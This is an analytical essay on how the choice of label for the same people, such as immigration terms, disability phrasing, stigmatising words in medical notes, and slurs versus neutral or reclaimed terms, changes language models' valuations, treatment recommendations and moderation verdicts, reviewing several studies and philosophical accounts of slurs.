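In October 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium ran the method on newer models and added immigration status to the categories (*LLM Exchange Rates Updated*). The groups of people "saved from terminal illness" included immigrants in general, legal immigrants, skilled immigrants, undocumented immigrants, illegal aliens, native-born Americans and agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. To save money, Arctotherium had the models answer without reasoning first.

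Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most highly. It treated one of them as worth more than three immigrants in general, four legal immigrants, almost seven skilled immigrants, more than 40 native-born Americans or roughly 7,000 ICE agents. It ranked "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, above only ICE agents.

Arctotherium doesn't give the ratio between "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien", but the other figures put it roughly between 40 and 70. The model valued one undocumented immigrant as much as about 40 native-born Americans, and it ranked native-born Americans above illegal aliens, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit follows because the model valued one undocumented immigrant as much as about 7,000 ICE agents and would rather save one illegal alien than 100 ICE agents. Both limits come from rounded figures and are approximate, as are the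 ratios in the table.

| Model | "Undocumented immigrants" | "Illegal aliens" | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | highest of all categories | second lowest | 40 to 70 |
| GPT-5 | about level with other immigrants | second lowest | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | well below native-born Americans | about 1/100 of native-born Americans | under 100 |
| Grok 4 Fast | about 1.3 times ICE agents | order similar to Haiku's | 1.3 at most |

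The GPT-5 ratio comes from two comparisons with ICE agents, whom the model valued about a third as much as illegal aliens and a thirty-third as much as legal immigrants. The figure for Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, assumes that ICE agents ranked last in that model too. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, gave almost the same results as GPT-5. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, valued native-born Americans 18 times as much as undocumented immigrants and ranked illegal aliens below even ICE agents.

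The results for Haiku show the risk of using one label to stand for a group. Comparing "undocumented immigrants" with native-born Americans would suggest that the model strongly favours people without legal status, while using "illegal aliens" in the same comparison would suggest that it slightly favours the native-born. Changing the label has an effect at least as large as the supposed effect of the group.

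These results come from one person with a limited budget, and elsewhere in the same project the results depended heavily on the measure. When the measure was people "saved from terminal illness", Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white lives at a small fraction of other lives. When Arctotherium used additional years of healthy life instead, the figure was about half. Arctotherium tested the immigration labels with only one measure. The models are also more than a year old, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

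### How far the two labels cover the same people

Part of the gap could arise because the labels refer to different people, as "Eskimo" and "Inuit" do. In US immigration law, an "alien" is anyone who is not a US citizen or national. A tourist who stays a week after her visa expires is therefore an alien without legal status, but few people would call her an immigrant. Speakers also disagree about which labels fit people who crossed the border without permission and then applied for asylum, or people who arrived as children and have temporary protection from deportation. Someone may call these people "undocumented" but deny that they are "illegal".

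These differences are much too small to explain a ratio of 40. Suppose 90% of the people called illegal aliens are also undocumented immigrants, and a judge values them as much as other undocumented immigrants but gives the remaining 10% no value. On average, the judge would then value an undocumented immigrant about 1.1 times as much as an illegal alien. For the ratio to reach 40, only 2.5% of the people called illegal aliens could also be undocumented immigrants, and nobody believes the overlap is that small.

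The model may still associate the two labels with different people. If "illegal alien" occurs mostly in texts about arrests, a model could treat the phrase as referring to criminals. But that would be an effect of the label's connotation, since both labels describe a person's immigration status, not their criminal record.

Another weakness of applying the exchange-rate method to labels is that a single question can offer a choice between 10 undocumented immigrants and 10 illegal aliens. A reader would naturally assume that the labels refer to different people, because a choice between a group and itself makes no sense. An ordinary swap test avoids this problem by never showing both labels together. The exchange-rate method could do the same by comparing each label only with sums of money or an unrelated group, and fitting a separate curve for each label.

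### The dispute over the wording of the question

A critic who reran the published code on GPT-4o argued that the size of the ratios depends heavily on how the question is phrased. In the original template, the model has to choose between, say, 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims saved, with no information about what happens to the other group. The model may therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, without assuming that anyone dies as a result.

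The critic's evidence came partly from GPT-4o-mini, which chose $30 for itself over saving a dying Muslim patient 68% of the time when the money was option B. Its explanation cited the tangible benefit of the money and gave no sign that it understood the patient would otherwise die. The paper's first author replied that he had always got the opposite answer from the same prompt, so this example is uncertain.

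The critic then changed the template so that each option stated both results, such as 600 Christians being saved and 500 Muslims dying, or the reverse. With the new wording, the value of one Japanese life fell from 6.2 American lives to 1.7. The ratio between atheists and Christians fell from 5.9 to 1.4, and the ratio between Nigerians and Americans from about 12 to 2. The order of the groups stayed the same.

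The first author answered that the researchers had deliberately asked about states of the world rather than a choice that causes deaths, but agreed that they should have made this clearer. He said that adding "who would otherwise die" to the original sentences had hardly affected the results. He also accepted that the models don't have one utility function for all situations. He reported that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, and compared this difference to the one between fast, intuitive thinking and slow deliberation in people.

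The critic replied that the paper had nevertheless described the figures as the value of lives. If the model is evaluating a piece of news, its answer reflects everything the news implies about the world. This objection is especially relevant to labels. A report that 100 "illegal aliens" have recovered suggests a different sort of writer and publication from one about 100 "undocumented immigrants", and a model may respond to those associations as well as to the recoveries.

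Nobody seems to have tried the new wording on the immigration labels. In the critic's test, the first two ratios shrank to between a fifth and three-tenths of their original size on a logarithmic scale. The same reduction would bring Haiku's ratio from between 40 and 70 down to between 2 and 3.5. This applies one model's result to another, so it is only a rough indication of how much of the published figure might be due to the template. Even a ratio of 2 between two names for the same people would be a serious fault.

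Mazeika and colleagues tested whether small changes to the prompt affected their results. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and the option letters, rephrased the question, and placed it after long stretches of computer code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But a strong correlation across hundreds of outcomes, from coffee mugs to lives saved, mainly shows that the broad order is stable. The ratio between two neighbouring outcomes could still change a lot.

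In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found that models' rankings of outcomes stayed similar across writing tasks, while the exchange rates between outcomes varied. They embedded 50 of the choices in tasks such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and let five models reason briefly before choosing. The rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model, the ratio was 3.68. In a related experiment on preferences between countries, changing the task significantly affected one model's choices in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10%.

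Trhlik and colleagues define the exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities rather than two numbers of people, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Arctotherium's. They also compared lives in different world regions, not under different immigration labels. But their results suggest that a single ratio from a single template is weak evidence of how a model would respond in another setting, and show that allowing some reasoning doesn't make the ratios stable.

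The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a related method to 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries based on the models' answers to questions such as whose growing influence they would welcome more. It has no immigration categories, so it can't show whether the gap between the two labels has narrowed.

### Contested terms in questions about policy

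*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a more conventional swap test on models released between 2024 and 2026, found a much smaller effect for immigration. It used pairs of policy questions that differed only in politically contested terms. One version might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, though not every topic in every country. Ten models answered each question five times, both by choosing from five options and in free text. Three of the ten models then scored the free-text answers.

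The outcome was the model's political position on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, answers were 0.74 points closer to a side's position when the question used that side's terms, and every model showed this effect in both formats. Changing the terms moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with public weights and in 4.2% for the three closed models. Nearly all of the closed models' reversals came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, whose answers reversed in 20.9% of pairs with fixed options. Neither Claude Haiku 5.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the other two closed models, exceeded 0.9%.

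The war in Gaza had the largest effect of any topic, at 1.10 points, followed by gun control at 1.01. Immigration had the smallest, at 0.28, possibly because developers paid more attention to "illegal immigrant", the most familiar example of a loaded term. Another possible reason is that models' answers on immigration policy are too stable for a change of wording to shift easily. The study was not designed to separate these explanations.

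These results are consistent with Arctotherium's. A model can recommend nearly the same border policy under both labels and still favour the people given one label when it has to choose whom to save. The terms here were also milder, since "illegal immigrants" lacks the word "alien", and the two projects tested different models. Finding out which of these differences mattered would require running both tests with all the labels on the same models.

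Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that their paired terms are not strictly equivalent. "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" differ in both noun and adjective, and contested terms can carry their own assumptions. The effect of 0.28 therefore doesn't reflect connotation alone.

Another test in the same project may help explain how the terms affect answers. When the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative but kept the question the same, the models' answers moved toward that user's side. Answers under the two descriptions differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. The user's race, gender, age and education had little influence. A model might treat "illegal immigrants" as a clue to the user's politics and adjust its answer to match, in which case it would be responding to the user rather than to the migrants.

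### Person-first and identity-first language

Labels for disabilities and illnesses are in some ways better suited to a swap test. Person-first language mentions the person before the condition, as in "person with autism", while identity-first language puts the condition first, as in "autistic person". Supporters of person-first language argue that a diagnosis should not define anyone. Many autistic and Deaf people prefer identity-first language because they regard autism or deafness as part of who they are. The two labels cover the same people by definition, so a difference in membership cannot explain a difference in a model's judgment.

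*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment with terms of this general kind. The researchers collected 56 phrases that refer to people with disabilities and grouped them by whether guidelines recommend or discourage them, but did not match them in pairs. They then replaced a pronoun in 1,000 sentences with these phrases. A toxicity classifier, a program that websites use to find abusive comments, scored each sentence from 0 to 1.

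Recommended phrases raised the score by an average of 0.007, and discouraged phrases raised it by 0.057. Both figures combine the effect of mentioning disability with the effect of the phrase chosen, because the original pronoun did not mention disability. The difference between them, 0.050, is closer to the effect of the label alone, but the two lists contain different phrases and may not cover the same disabilities in the same proportions.

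Some discouraged terms are insults, so it is partly appropriate for a classifier to react to them. But the classifier can also penalise disabled people who use such a term about themselves. The program in this experiment is from an older generation and could only produce a score, so the result now matters mainly as an early demonstration of the method.

Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, had models rewrite Reddit sentences about autism. The models wrote once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people, and once as a neurotypical person (someone who is not autistic or otherwise neurodivergent) addressing other neurotypical people. These personas belong to different groups, so any difference between the texts is a group effect. The study doesn't show whether "person with autism" would have produced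 a different text from "autistic person".

Across 13,274 usable pairs from seven models, the neurotypical versions kept slightly more of the original wording, with a difference of 0.019 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared words. The two versions preserved the meaning equally well. In most models they were very similar to each other, and often differed mainly in a heading that described the task.

One model, Mistral NeMo, often returned only the words "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic voice, although it wrote a normal paraphrase for the neurotypical one. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that its safety training left it without a stable representation of how autistic people communicate. Empty answers are weak evidence for this, because they can also result from a model mishandling a prompt. Rizvi and colleagues also report a high similarity, 0.859, between the model's two versions, which is hard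 to reconcile with one of them often being blank.

A proper test of the two styles would be simple. A reference letter could describe a job applicant as "an autistic person" or "a person with autism", and a model could rate her suitability. The experimenter could also vary the writer, for instance by attributing half the letters to a doctor and half to the applicant herself. The results would then show whether the model treats the wording as evidence about the writer.

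### Stigmatising language in medical notes

The most extensive recent evidence on illness concerns doctors' notes about patients. Earlier research found that doctors who read a note with disparaging language recommended less intensive treatment than doctors who read a neutral version. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from Johns Hopkins University, tested whether language models do the same.

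Clinical experts wrote a neutral case description for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, liver cirrhosis, and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain but has no laboratory test. For each description, the researchers prepared 21 edits that replaced words, phrases or sentences. Seven cast doubt on what the patient reported, seven blamed the patient, and seven were disparaging in other ways. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

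The researchers tested each description without edits, with 1, 4 or 7 edits of a single type, and with 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 edits of mixed types. They made 128 copies of each version, varying the name, age, gender and, except for sickle cell disease, race. Each model therefore answered 1,920 prompts per condition, or 69,120 for the treatment question across nine models and four conditions.

For each prompt, the model chose one of four treatment plans. For cirrhosis, the least intensive plan, reminding the patient to take his medicine, scored 0. Adding either a hospital stay to remove excess fluid or a referral for a liver transplant scored 50, and adding both scored 100. The models also completed a ten-item questionnaire that researchers had developed to measure doctors' attitudes to a patient. Its questions include how much the doctor respects the patient and how likely the patient is to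 exaggerate discomfort.

All nine models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, tended to choose less intensive treatment when the note contained stigmatising language. A single edit produced a statistically significant change, and the scores fell further with more edits. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 were the most affected, and GLM-5 the least.

Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment, while blame had the largest effect on attitudes. Treatment scores fell most for fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the model has no objective test result to weigh against the doubts in the note. For sickle cell disease, treatment changed least but attitudes worsened most. Standard guidelines for treating pain may have limited the change in treatment, while the common medical prejudice that these patients are seeking drugs affected the attitude answers.

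Attitude scores fell in every model and for every condition, even where the recommended treatment hardly changed. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the model's underlying representation of the patient has deteriorated. The questionnaire can't establish that, because it only records more of the model's answers. It does show that measuring only the recommended treatment would miss part of the label's effect.

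The stigmatising edits to the notes had a much larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main source of unequal treatment by medical AI is shifting from open demographic prejudice to the wording of notes. But the comparison is uneven, because changing a patient's race alters a word or two, whereas the stigmatising versions contained up to 21 edits, all in the same direction. A fairer comparison would set one edit against one demographic change. It would also have to consider whether doctors write disparaging notes more often about some groups than others. If so, the wording would itself be a route for demographic bias.

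### Why these edits change more than a label

Most of the edits change the note's claims about the patient, as these examples show, and few replace one name for a group with another.

| Neutral note | Stigmatising note | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | whether the writer believes the patient |
| testing of movement "is limited by discomfort" | "poor effort" in the same test | the reason for the poor result |
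| "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | how often it happens, and who is at fault |
| 8–10 pain crises a year that usually require opioids | "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | the number of crises disappears, and a dependence appears |

A doctor might reasonably respond to some of these changes. "Poor effort" is a claim that the test result is unreliable, and a colleague who examined the patient may have had grounds for making it. "Noncompliant" implies that the patient could have taken his medicine and chose not to, though it also sounds like a label for a type of patient. In the neutral version, he had difficulty getting to the pharmacy. The two notes give the same laboratory results but describe the patient's behaviour differently.

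The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of tone and altered information, which isn't strictly a label effect but matters in a hospital because real notes contain both. The 128 copies of each version tell the same story with different personal details, so the statistical significance of the result shows only that it holds across names and ages. There is only one story per condition, and a different story about cirrhosis might have produced a larger or smaller change.

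A stricter test in the same setting could replace "patient with sickle cell disease" with "sickler". Both terms refer to the same people and neither describes their behaviour, but a 2013 survey that Huang and colleagues cite found that emergency doctors who use "sickler" tend to have more negative attitudes toward these patients.

### What reasoning and rewriting achieved

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. One was to raise the reasoning setting to high; in the main experiment, it had been off or at the minimum. This reduced the effect on treatment but did not remove it, and scores still fell as the number of edits increased. The benefit was weaker in the most heavily edited notes. For cirrhosis, where they tested Gemini, it almost vanished.

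*Utility Engineering*'s first author similarly reported that exchange rates moved toward 1 when models reasoned, but apparently did not reach it. In both cases, the models with little or no reasoning showed the largest distortions. Figures such as Haiku's ratio of 40 to 70 may therefore exaggerate the effect in products that reason by default, but they remain relevant to cheap, fast systems that sort large numbers of records with one-word answers.

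For the other remedy, the researchers gave the model definitions of doubt, blame and disparagement, and asked it to rewrite the note in neutral language while keeping all the medical facts. The model then made its decision from the rewritten note. This worked less well than reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty recognising stigmatising language even though it influences them. Another possible explanation is that the edited notes lack information. A model that reads "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" can remove the insult, but it can't recover the fact that the patient has 8 to 10 pain crises a year, or that discomfort rather than a lack of effort limited the test of movement. Even a perfect rewrite would contain less evidence in the patient's favour than the neutral note. Researchers could test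 this explanation by having human experts rewrite the same edited notes without seeing the originals. If models still chose less intensive treatment from the experts' versions, lost or altered information would be at least partly responsible.

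## Slurs and their neutral counterparts

Using a slur instead of a neutral label seems to change what a reader learns about a person much less than most of the edits to the doctors' notes did. "Boche", an insult for Germans from the time of the First World War, appears to apply to the same people as "German". Someone who reads that the tenant in flat 3 is a Boche learns that he is German, and also that the writer probably dislikes Germans.

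The neutral counterpart thesis is the claim, generalised from such cases, that every slur has a non-derogatory counterpart that refers to the same people and differs from the slur only in some other respect. If the thesis is true, slurs are nearly ideal for a swap test, because no difference in who the terms refer to could distort the result.

In *Slurring Words*, Anderson and Lepore (2011) say that many philosophers, though not all, assume that a slur and its neutral counterpart make the same claim about a person. Their evidence for this is what happens when someone contradicts a slur. If one person says "Karl is a Boche" and another answers "No, he isn't," the answer denies that Karl is German but doesn't withdraw the insult to Germans. "Karl is not a Boche" is insulting too. The insult therefore doesn't seem to be part of the claim about Karl.

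### What a slur adds

Philosophers disagree about what a slur adds to its neutral counterpart, and their answers affect how a reader should treat a person described with a slur. Suppose a landlord writes, "The Boche in flat 3 is a good tenant," and the reader also has the tenant's payment record. Should the reader think less of the tenant than if the landlord had written "the German"?

Hom (2008), in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets*, treats the addition as part of the word's meaning. On his account, a slur expresses a complex property that depends on the stereotypes and discriminatory practices of the racist institutions behind it. Calling Karl a Boche means, roughly, that he ought to suffer certain treatment because of the bad qualities he has as a German. Nobody deserves such treatment for such a reason, so the word is true of no one. Strictly speaking, this contradicts the neutral counterpart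 thesis, since "German" applies to millions of people and "Boche" to none, although bigots use it for the same people. If Hom is right, the landlord has said something false about his tenant, and a reader who recognises this has no reason to lower the tenant's rating.

The sentence "Karl is not a Boche" is offensive, though it should be harmless if a slur is only a false description. Hom (2025) replies in *Inflammatory Content* that nobody can understand the sentence, with or without the "not", without sorting people by a racist category, and that the speaker implies this is a proper way to sort them. He answers the objection that many bigots couldn't say what their slurs mean by pointing out that people use the word "water" competently without knowing any chemistry.

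Other philosophers think that a slur expresses an attitude without adding a factual claim. The linguist Christopher Potts analysed words such as "damn" in this way. In "That damn dog is barking again!", the word shows the speaker's irritation but doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. In their 2025 book *Inflammatory Language*, Una Stojnić and Ernie Lepore object that bigots also use slurs in casual conversation, without any strong feeling at the time.

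Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, defends a view of slurs that doesn't require the speaker to be in a heated state. On her view, a slur refers to the same group as its neutral counterpart, expresses contempt for the members because they belong to it, and presents their membership as what defines them. Only the reference affects whether a sentence is true. Contempt is a stance and not a belief, so a speaker can sincerely deny that Germans are despicable and still express contempt by calling them "Boche".

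On this view, the slur in the landlord's sentence is evidence about the landlord. It can indirectly affect the rating, because praise from a man who despises Germans is, if anything, more convincing than praise from a friend, and a complaint from him is less convincing. But the payment record does not depend on his attitude, so a reader who relies on it should give the same rating with either word.

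Camp (2013), in *Slurring Perspectives*, argues that slurs present a perspective that unprejudiced hearers want to resist but find hard to dislodge. A perspective influences which facts stand out and how people explain them. After seeing a German tenant called a "Boche", a reader might take a single late payment as typical of Germans instead of as a slip. Camp's account doesn't justify rating the tenant lower, but it suggests that readers may do so anyway. A language model could learn to do the same if the training texts that contain a slur tend to dwell on faults.

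Anderson and Lepore propose that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, not because of anything they communicate. Usually the people a slur targets have declared it prohibited, and using it offends everybody who respects the ban. This explains why even a quoted slur can offend, although a quoted word normally doesn't contribute its meaning to the sentence, and why newsreaders say "the N-word" when nobody could mistake the quotation for their own words. It also explains how "colored", which African Americans once used for themselves, became a slur, as did some of the outsiders' names discussed earlier. Such bans can fail. When Jesse Jackson called for an end to the word "black" in 1988, many African Americans kept using it because they associated it with pride and political strength. On this view, the landlord in the tenant's case has broken a rule, but the slur itself doesn't express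 anything bad about the tenant.

Jeshion accepts that breaking a taboo causes some of the offence but argues that it cannot explain how slurs degrade people. In her example, two homophobic friends direct a slur at a man they believe is gay. He barely understands English, nobody else is present, and he will never meet anyone who could explain the word to him. Nobody takes offence or ever will, but the slur still degrades him.

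None of these accounts gives a reader who has the payment record a reason to rate the tenant lower, but they do allow the reader to react differently to the landlord's sentence. Hedger, in *The Semantics of Racial Slurs*, notes that ordinary speakers refuse to agree with a sentence containing a slur but accept the same sentence with the neutral term. He concludes that many such sentences are neither true nor false. An experimenter who measures how often a model agrees that "the Boche in flat 3 is a good tenant" could therefore mistake a refusal to endorse the wording for a low opinion of the tenant.

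### Slurs without a neutral counterpart

Not every slur has a neutral counterpart. Jeshion grants that the groups slurs target often have a neutral name, "but not always", and she treats gendered slurs separately. An insult for women whom the speaker thinks promiscuous, for example, has no clear counterpart, because "woman" covers too many people and "promiscuous woman" repeats the accusation. Anderson and Lepore also mention speakers who apply a racial slur to only part of a group, such as the comedian Chris Rock, who said in a routine that he loved black people but hated those he called by the n-word.

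One reply is that a slur doesn't need an existing neutral counterpart, as long as it could have one. Anderson and Lepore quote the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby as saying this. The reply may save the thesis, but it doesn't help an experimenter, because a newly invented word has no history of use for a model to have learned from.

Another reply, from Jeshion, is that a slur's basic use refers to the whole group, and that narrower and wider uses grew out of it. She adds that a slur can contain a description without applying only to people who fit it. One slur for Hispanic people comes from the name of a food, but bigots also use it for those who never eat that food. These replies work reasonably well for slurs about nationality, religion or race, but are less convincing for the insult to supposedly promiscuous women, because whether that word applies seems to depend on the speaker's view of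 someone's conduct.

A slur and its counterpart can also be the same word. Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2023) compiled 261 terms from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya for *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*. Local annotators helped compile the terms and marked 17 of them as both a group's name and a slur. One is the German "Schwule", a name gay men use for themselves that others use as a slur. A swap test cannot compare the two uses because the spelling is the same, so the experimenter would have to change the surrounding text or the speaker.

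### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a targeted group sometimes take over a slur for their own purposes, which linguists call reclamation. The best-known success is "queer", which activists began to reclaim in the late 1980s and which many people now use as a neutral name for an identity. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) uses Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. Pride reclamation, as with "queer", presents the word as an acceptable name for the group. Insular reclamation, as with the n-word, expresses camaraderie among members, but the word remains unacceptable as a name for the group.

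Jeshion explains reclamation as a slur acquiring a second meaning. Anderson and Lepore object that an outsider cannot choose the friendly sense of the n-word the way anyone can choose between the meanings of an ordinary ambiguous word. They compare the taboo on a slur to trade sanctions, which usually exempt medical supplies. The taboo likewise exempts members of the targeted group under certain conditions.

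Hom explains the exemption through what a listener can reasonably infer. Someone who uses a slur for a friend from his own group also targets himself. Unless he hates himself or has a poor sense of humour, he must have another purpose, which a listener can recognise as protest against the ideology behind the slur. When an outsider uses the word, bigotry is the more obvious explanation. Hom has heard, though, that some Latino speakers use the n-word acceptably among African Americans, and he suggests that listeners accept it because these speakers have experienced similar bigotry.

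A reclaimed slur refers to the same people as before, but its message depends on who uses it. This is not a label effect, because the label stays the same. However, a program that judges a slur without considering who wrote it will misread either the insult or the friendly use.

### How moderation software handles reclaimed slurs

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how the software social networks use to find abusive posts treats reclaimed slurs. They turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates with a gap for a slur, and filled the gaps with eight different slurs for LGBTQ people. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the targeted group, and if its author was an outsider. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful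 in the first case and 82.4% in the second. Part of this difference follows from the instructions, which counted the pejorative use of a slur as harmful only when the author was an outsider.

The researchers then tested five programs, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, on 464 posts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group. None scored above 0.24 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged posts that were harmful with the share of harmful posts that were flagged. The scores were low partly because so few of the posts were harmful (about 15, judging from the published rates). LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged only about 15% of the harmless posts when given four worked examples and a statement of the author's identity, yet its F1 was 0.23. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged more than half when given neither.

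The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments, but at least 19% in the language models' scores when the prompt didn't mention the author. The rest of the post stayed the same, so this resembles a label effect, although the slurs refer to different groups and some have been reclaimed more than others. Dorn and colleagues left a comparison with neutral terms such as "gay" to future work.

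### How far members of the targeted groups agree

The models in that study are now obsolete, but annotators' judgments remain the standard for testing newer ones. Chance and colleagues studied how consistent those judgments are. They selected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. They recruited 21 annotators through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and each annotator assessed posts containing a slur for their own community. The annotators saw only the text of each post, without the author's profile or any replies.

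The annotators disagreed a great deal, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When they assumed that the post's author belonged to the group and said whether they would want software to report the post as hate speech, alpha was 0.17 for the n-word and the f-word and 0.20 for the b-word. They agreed somewhat more on whether the slur was derogatory, with alpha ranging from 0.19 to 0.33.

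Some disagreements came from differences in background knowledge. One annotator took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" to refer to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Others came from personal views about who can reclaim a slur. A transgender annotator saw the f-slur as belonging to gay men who are not transgender, and so did not feel entitled to reclaim it.

Alpha can be low even when annotators mostly agree. If 95% of all answers are "report" and the exceptions fall at random, any two annotators agree about 90% of the time, but alpha is close to zero. This may be why alpha was −0.06 for n-word posts when annotators imagined an outsider as the author. Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. Dorn and colleagues gave annotators a detailed definition of harm and reported a kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.80 for posts by members of the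 group. They also discarded 88 cases of extreme disagreement. Chance and colleagues offered no training and asked what the annotators themselves wanted, so some of the disagreement may be about what a platform should remove rather than what a post means.

They also compared these answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier that its operators are now retiring. For each post, they calculated the distance between the share of annotators who would report it and Perspective's "identity attack" score. The table shows the average distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

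| Slur | If the author belongs to the group | If the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to annotators' judgments when the author was assumed to be an outsider, and far from them when the author was assumed to be Black. No post with the n-word scored below 0.40. Comparing a program's score directly with a share of annotators is debatable, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap triples when only the assumed author changes. Perspective also gave a high score to a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, because the British slang word for a cigarette is spelled like an anti-gay slur.

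### What newer models decide and how they explain it

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four moderation systems on the same 300 posts. Each either classified a slur as reclaimed or derogatory or gave an output that the researchers could convert into one of these labels. Across all posts, agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3 did better than chance, with a kappa of 0.04.

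One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful, but its developers built it mainly to screen requests to chatbots. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Chance and Chang conclude that these systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. This is uncertain because the annotators whose majority vote served as the standard agreed little with one another. When they only had to say whether a slur was reclaimed in any way, their agreement (alpha) was 0.211 for the b-word, 0.096 for the f-word and −0.025 for the n-word. The models' results follow the same order. No model can reliably match a majority vote when agreement among the annotators is close to chance, and the researchers acknowledge that this disagreement limits their conclusions. The researchers also counted as derogatory every use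 that annotators had not called reclaimed, which would include the post about cigarettes if most annotators saw no reclamation in it.

Five of the systems explained their verdicts. Chance and Chang grouped the explanations by the system's verdict, whether or not it was correct, and looked for the most distinctive words in each group. For the f-word, explanations of derogatory verdicts mentioned sexualisation and sexual orientation, while explanations of reclaimed verdicts mentioned identity and relationships. For the b-word, the distinctive words were "stereotypes" and "demean" for derogatory verdicts, and "affectionately", "playful" and "empowerment" for reclaimed ones. Explanations of reclaimed verdicts for the n-word used general words such as "communities" and "agency" and did not name Black people as the community.

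The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 then agreed more with the annotators, while Llama 3 and WildChat agreed less. The models' explanations began to repeat the definitions, and "reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, even became the most distinctive term in explanations of why an n-word was derogatory. A model's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of how it reached its verdict.

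The new prompt also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the group. The original prompt did not mention this assumption, so some of the improvement may come from the information about the author rather than from the definitions.

ShieldGemma, a moderation system from Google, received only a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang describe this as a uniform shift that did not help the system tell the two apart. Their averages suggest that the statement helped slightly but also made the system more lenient toward real insults.

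### Judging the sentence, the speaker and the people named

When a landlord calls his tenant a Boche, a slur for a German, a reader can judge the sentence, the landlord or the tenant. The sentence may be false or unfit to publish, and the landlord may be a bigot, but neither would make the tenant less reliable. The moderation studies covered only judgments of sentences and speakers.

| Study | What annotators or programs judged | Object of the judgment |
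|---|---|---|
| Dorn and colleagues | whether a post is harmful, given its author's group | the sentence, in light of the speaker |
| Chance and colleagues | whether software should report a post | the sentence, in light of the speaker |
| Chance and colleagues | whether a use is derogatory | what the speaker does with the word |
| Chance and Chang | whether a use is reclaimed or derogatory | what the speaker does with the word |

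Perspective's scores, like the toxicity scores for disability phrases, apply to the whole sentence. A high score therefore doesn't show a negative judgment of the people named, or even that the slur raised the score. Maronikolakis and colleagues listed the ten words in each country that most influenced a model that sorted hateful posts by severity. The German list contained one slur and four terms for targeted groups, and the Indian list contained two slurs and five such terms. A sentence can therefore get a worse score just because it mentions Muslims or Jews.

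The Serbian experiments on names for the Romani asked people to judge the group itself under a derogatory term and a neutral one. No published study appears to have done this with a current language model, using a slur and its neutral counterpart. The comparison with "gay" that Dorn and colleagues proposed would still measure the harmfulness of posts rather than judgments of the group.

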